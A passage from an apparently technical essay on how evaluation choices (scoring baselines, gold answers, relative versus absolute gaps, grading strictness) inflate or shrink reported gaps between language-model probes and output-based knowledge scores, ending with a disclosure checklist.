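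On the B58 question, plain probability and P(True) rank seven of the 15 pairs of candidates in the same order and seven in the opposite order, with one tie. P(True) and the probe agree on 11 pairs. If the gap means disagreement, it is larger here between the two external scores, plain probability and P(True), than between P(True) and the probe.

Closing the gap between a model's judgements and its generation probabilities doesn't necessarily add knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to make its judgements follow its generation probabilities on questions about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal. The correlation between the two rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the AUC of its judgements fell from 0.970 to 0.935.

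### Absolute and relative gaps

On the B58 question, the probe's lead over P(True) is 0.375 in absolute terms and 0.375 / 0.625 = 60% in relative terms. Its lead over plain probability is 0.625, or 0.625 / 0.375 = 167%. A weaker external score therefore raises the relative gap because it both increases the difference and decreases the denominator.

The relative gap also depends on the baseline. Random scoring gives an average K of 0.5, so that score, rather than 0, represents no knowledge. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores leaves 0.125 for P(True) and 0.5 for the probe, which raises the probe's relative lead from 60% to 300%. In a study with an external K of 0.60 and an internal K of 0.84, the same subtraction would raise the relative gap from 40% to 240%.

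Ashuach and colleagues report a third kind of figure, which is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the better score closes:

(internal − external) / (1 − external).

In the example with 0.60 and 0.84, this is 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%. On the B58 question it is 100% whichever external score we use, because the probe's ranking is perfect.

A perfect score may not be the right upper limit, however. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe against a floor, which is how well some simple inputs predict the target, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict it:

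(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the share of variance that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the range between floor and ceiling, the probe's score rose from 78% to 82%, so the drop in explained variance does not by itself show that the hidden states became less informative.

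For factual questions, the floor could be the K of a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer. The ceiling would be a K of 1, minus the effect of labelling mistakes, because the text alone determines the right label. *Inside-Out* has no text-only classifier, so we can't calculate this figure for its probe.

### The same choices across a whole study

In *Inside-Out*, the sizes of the gaps on K and K* aren't comparable. K* is 0 whenever the top-ranked candidate is wrong. With the gold answer included, the probe's top candidate was correct on 32.0% of questions, so neither its average K* nor the absolute gap can exceed about 0.32. The relative gap can still be large. If the probe averaged 0.27 and the best external score averaged 0.18, the absolute gap would be 0.09 and the relative gap 50%. On a difficult dataset, K* therefore tends to give a smaller absolute gap and a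 larger relative gap than K.

**The external score.** Leaving out P(True) would have made every gap in *Inside-Out* larger. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* how much the choice of external score can matter. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B 1,000 logic problems whose possible answers were true, false and unknown. Their probe, trained on differently worded problems, got 83.0% right.

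| External score | Accuracy | Probe's absolute lead | Probe's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer string | 33.3% | 49.7 points | 149% |
| Raw scores of the answer tokens | 57.4% | 25.6 points | 45% |
| Whole string, with a correction | 60.2% | 22.8 points | 38% |

Without correction, whole-string scoring gave "unknown" as the answer to 999 of the 1,000 problems. To correct this, Yan and colleagues added one constant to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false". They chose the constants on other problems, without using the correct answers, so that the three answers would come up about equally often. This fixed 371 wrong answers but made 102 right answers wrong.

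The candidates in *Inside-Out* are names that change with each question, so this exact correction wouldn't work there. The closest equivalent is probably to divide an answer's probability by its probability without the question, as Holtzman and colleagues did. *Inside-Out* doesn't report that score, and using it might have reduced the gap.

Gekhman and colleagues added gold answers to 64% of questions. When they left these answers out, they set K to 0 for every score on the 56% of questions that had no correct sample. Including these zeros makes the absolute gap less than half as large as it is on the other questions. The relative gap doesn't change, because the zeros shrink both averages by the same factor.

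Adding the gold answer raised K for both plain probability and the probe, but much more for the probe. In 97% of the cases where K rose under plain probability, the model had sampled no correct answer, so K had been 0 and rose if the gold answer outscored even one wrong candidate. Under plain probability, K* fell in seven of the 12 combinations of model and relation. This happened when a sampled wording of the right answer outscored every wrong answer but the gold wording did not.

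Adding the gold answer increases the probe's absolute lead over plain probability. The discussion of this comparison doesn't cover P(True). This omission matters because P(True) can give a high score to an answer that was never sampled, as it does for "Volvo Buses".

About 8% of the questions had no wrong samples. Setting K to 1 on these questions instead of dropping them would have raised both averages and shrunk the gap. For example, averages of 0.60 and 0.84 would become 0.63 and 0.85, and the relative gap would fall from 40% to 35%.

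### Why a 40% gap in K gives a gain of only 2.5 points

If hidden states contain more knowledge than outputs, choosing answers with a probe should make a model more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by selecting one of the model's sampled answers for each question. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
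|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe's top sample | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe's top candidate, gold answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect chooser among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

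The probe beats greedy decoding by only 2.5 points on average, although its average K is 40% higher than that of the best external score. One reason is that K counts every correctly ranked pair, while accuracy depends only on the top answer. Suppose a question has one correct candidate and 200 wrong ones. If an external score ranks 50 wrong answers above the correct one and the probe ranks five above it, K is 0.75 for the external score and 0.975 for the probe, a relative gap of 30%, but the top-ranked answer is wrong in both cases.

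The samples also limit the probe's accuracy. Even a perfect chooser would get only 44.3%, because the other questions have no correct sample. Any method of choosing among them can therefore gain at most 23.1 points over greedy decoding, and the probe gains about 11% of that. K doesn't have this limit, because the researchers added the missing gold answers before calculating it.

The baselines are different too. The 40% gap is measured against P(True), and the 2.5 points against greedy decoding. The probe's advantage over the most probable sample is only 1.4 points. The table has no row for choosing answers with P(True), so it doesn't show whether the probe would beat the best external score at this task.

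Switching from K to accuracy changes which model seems to have the most hidden knowledge. Gemma has the largest relative gap in K, at 57%, but the probe raises its accuracy by only 1.0 point. Llama has the smallest relative gap, at 14%, but the probe raises its accuracy by 3.3 points.

Adding the gold answer raises the probe's accuracy by another 8.3 points, to 32.0%. No user could get this gain, because it requires someone to supply the right answer. The gain may also be possible without hidden states, since P(True) might improve a lot with the added answers, although choosing by plain probability would gain almost nothing.

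Gekhman and colleagues describe this increase as an additional 40% improvement, which is easy to confuse with the 40% gap in K. The 40% improvement is the difference between the gain over greedy decoding with the gold answer (52%) and without it (12%). Relative to the probe's 23.7%, the increase is 35%.

### Which questions and answers count

A gap looks larger if researchers measure it only on questions that the model got wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that Qwen3-4B gave 82 wrong answers to 1,200 logic questions and that a probe judged 63.4% of those 82 correctly. The model scores 0% on these questions by definition, so the gap seems to be 63 points. Over all 1,200 questions, the probe scored 95.0% and the model 93.2%, a gap of 1.8 points. These figures imply that the probe corrected about 52 of the model's mistakes but made about 30 mistakes on questions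 that the model got right.

The measured gap also depends on how many phrasings of each question are tried. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if at least one wording of a question produces a correct answer. This tends to raise measured external knowledge and so shrink the gap, though it also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. Its labels stabilized at about ten paraphrases. *Inside-Out* used one phrasing per question, so some knowledge it calls hidden might appear under another wording or, as Calderon and colleagues suggest, with more context.

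Strict grading can hide external knowledge too. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that output "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch, which exact matching marked wrong because the gold answer was "Tuckahoe marble". When the researchers restricted the model to names the database lists for that relation, it gave the full answer, although a list of allowed answers also makes guessing easier.

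If exact matching applies only to the generated answers, while the probe scores the database's own wording, the measured gap will be too large. If both sides use the same labels, exact matching can widen or narrow the gap. Counting "Volvo" as wrong reduces the probe's lead over P(True) on the B58 question from 0.375 to 0.2, but raises its lead over plain probability from 0.625 to 1.

### What to disclose

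To compare a gap with one from another study, readers need to know how the researchers made each of these choices:

| Choice | Usual effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing few external scores | Inflates | A better one may be missing |
| Training only the internal score | Inflates | The labels help only one side |
| Drawing more samples or using any successful phrasing | Shrinks | The outputs get more chances, including lucky ones |
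| Using a fixed cutoff instead of a ranking | Either | A poorly placed cutoff can hurt either score |
| Counting ties as failures | Inflates, if output scores tie more often | Each tie lowers external K |
| Taking distractors from the model's samples | Inflates, against plain probability | They are wrong answers that the model finds probable |
| Using easy distractors | Shrinks | Every score ranks them correctly |
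| Adding unsampled gold answers | Inflates, against plain probability | The model gives them very low probabilities |
| Dropping questions with only correct samples | Inflates | Both sides would score 1 on them |
| Keeping only questions the model got wrong | Inflates | The probe's own mistakes elsewhere disappear |
| Reporting the gap as a percentage of external K | Gives a larger number | It divides by a number below 1 |

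A report should also give the internal and external averages, since neither can be worked out from the relative gap alone. It should include the chance level, the number of questions each filter removed, the prompts, the sampling settings and the labels' error rate. If it combines results from several models, it should specify whether the overall figure is the average of their percentages or one percentage calculated from their average scores. In the accuracy table, the improvement with the gold answer added is 53% by the first method and 51% by the second.

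The most useful data to publish are each candidate's label and all of its scores. For the B58 question, every row of the first table in this section comes from six labels and 24 scores.
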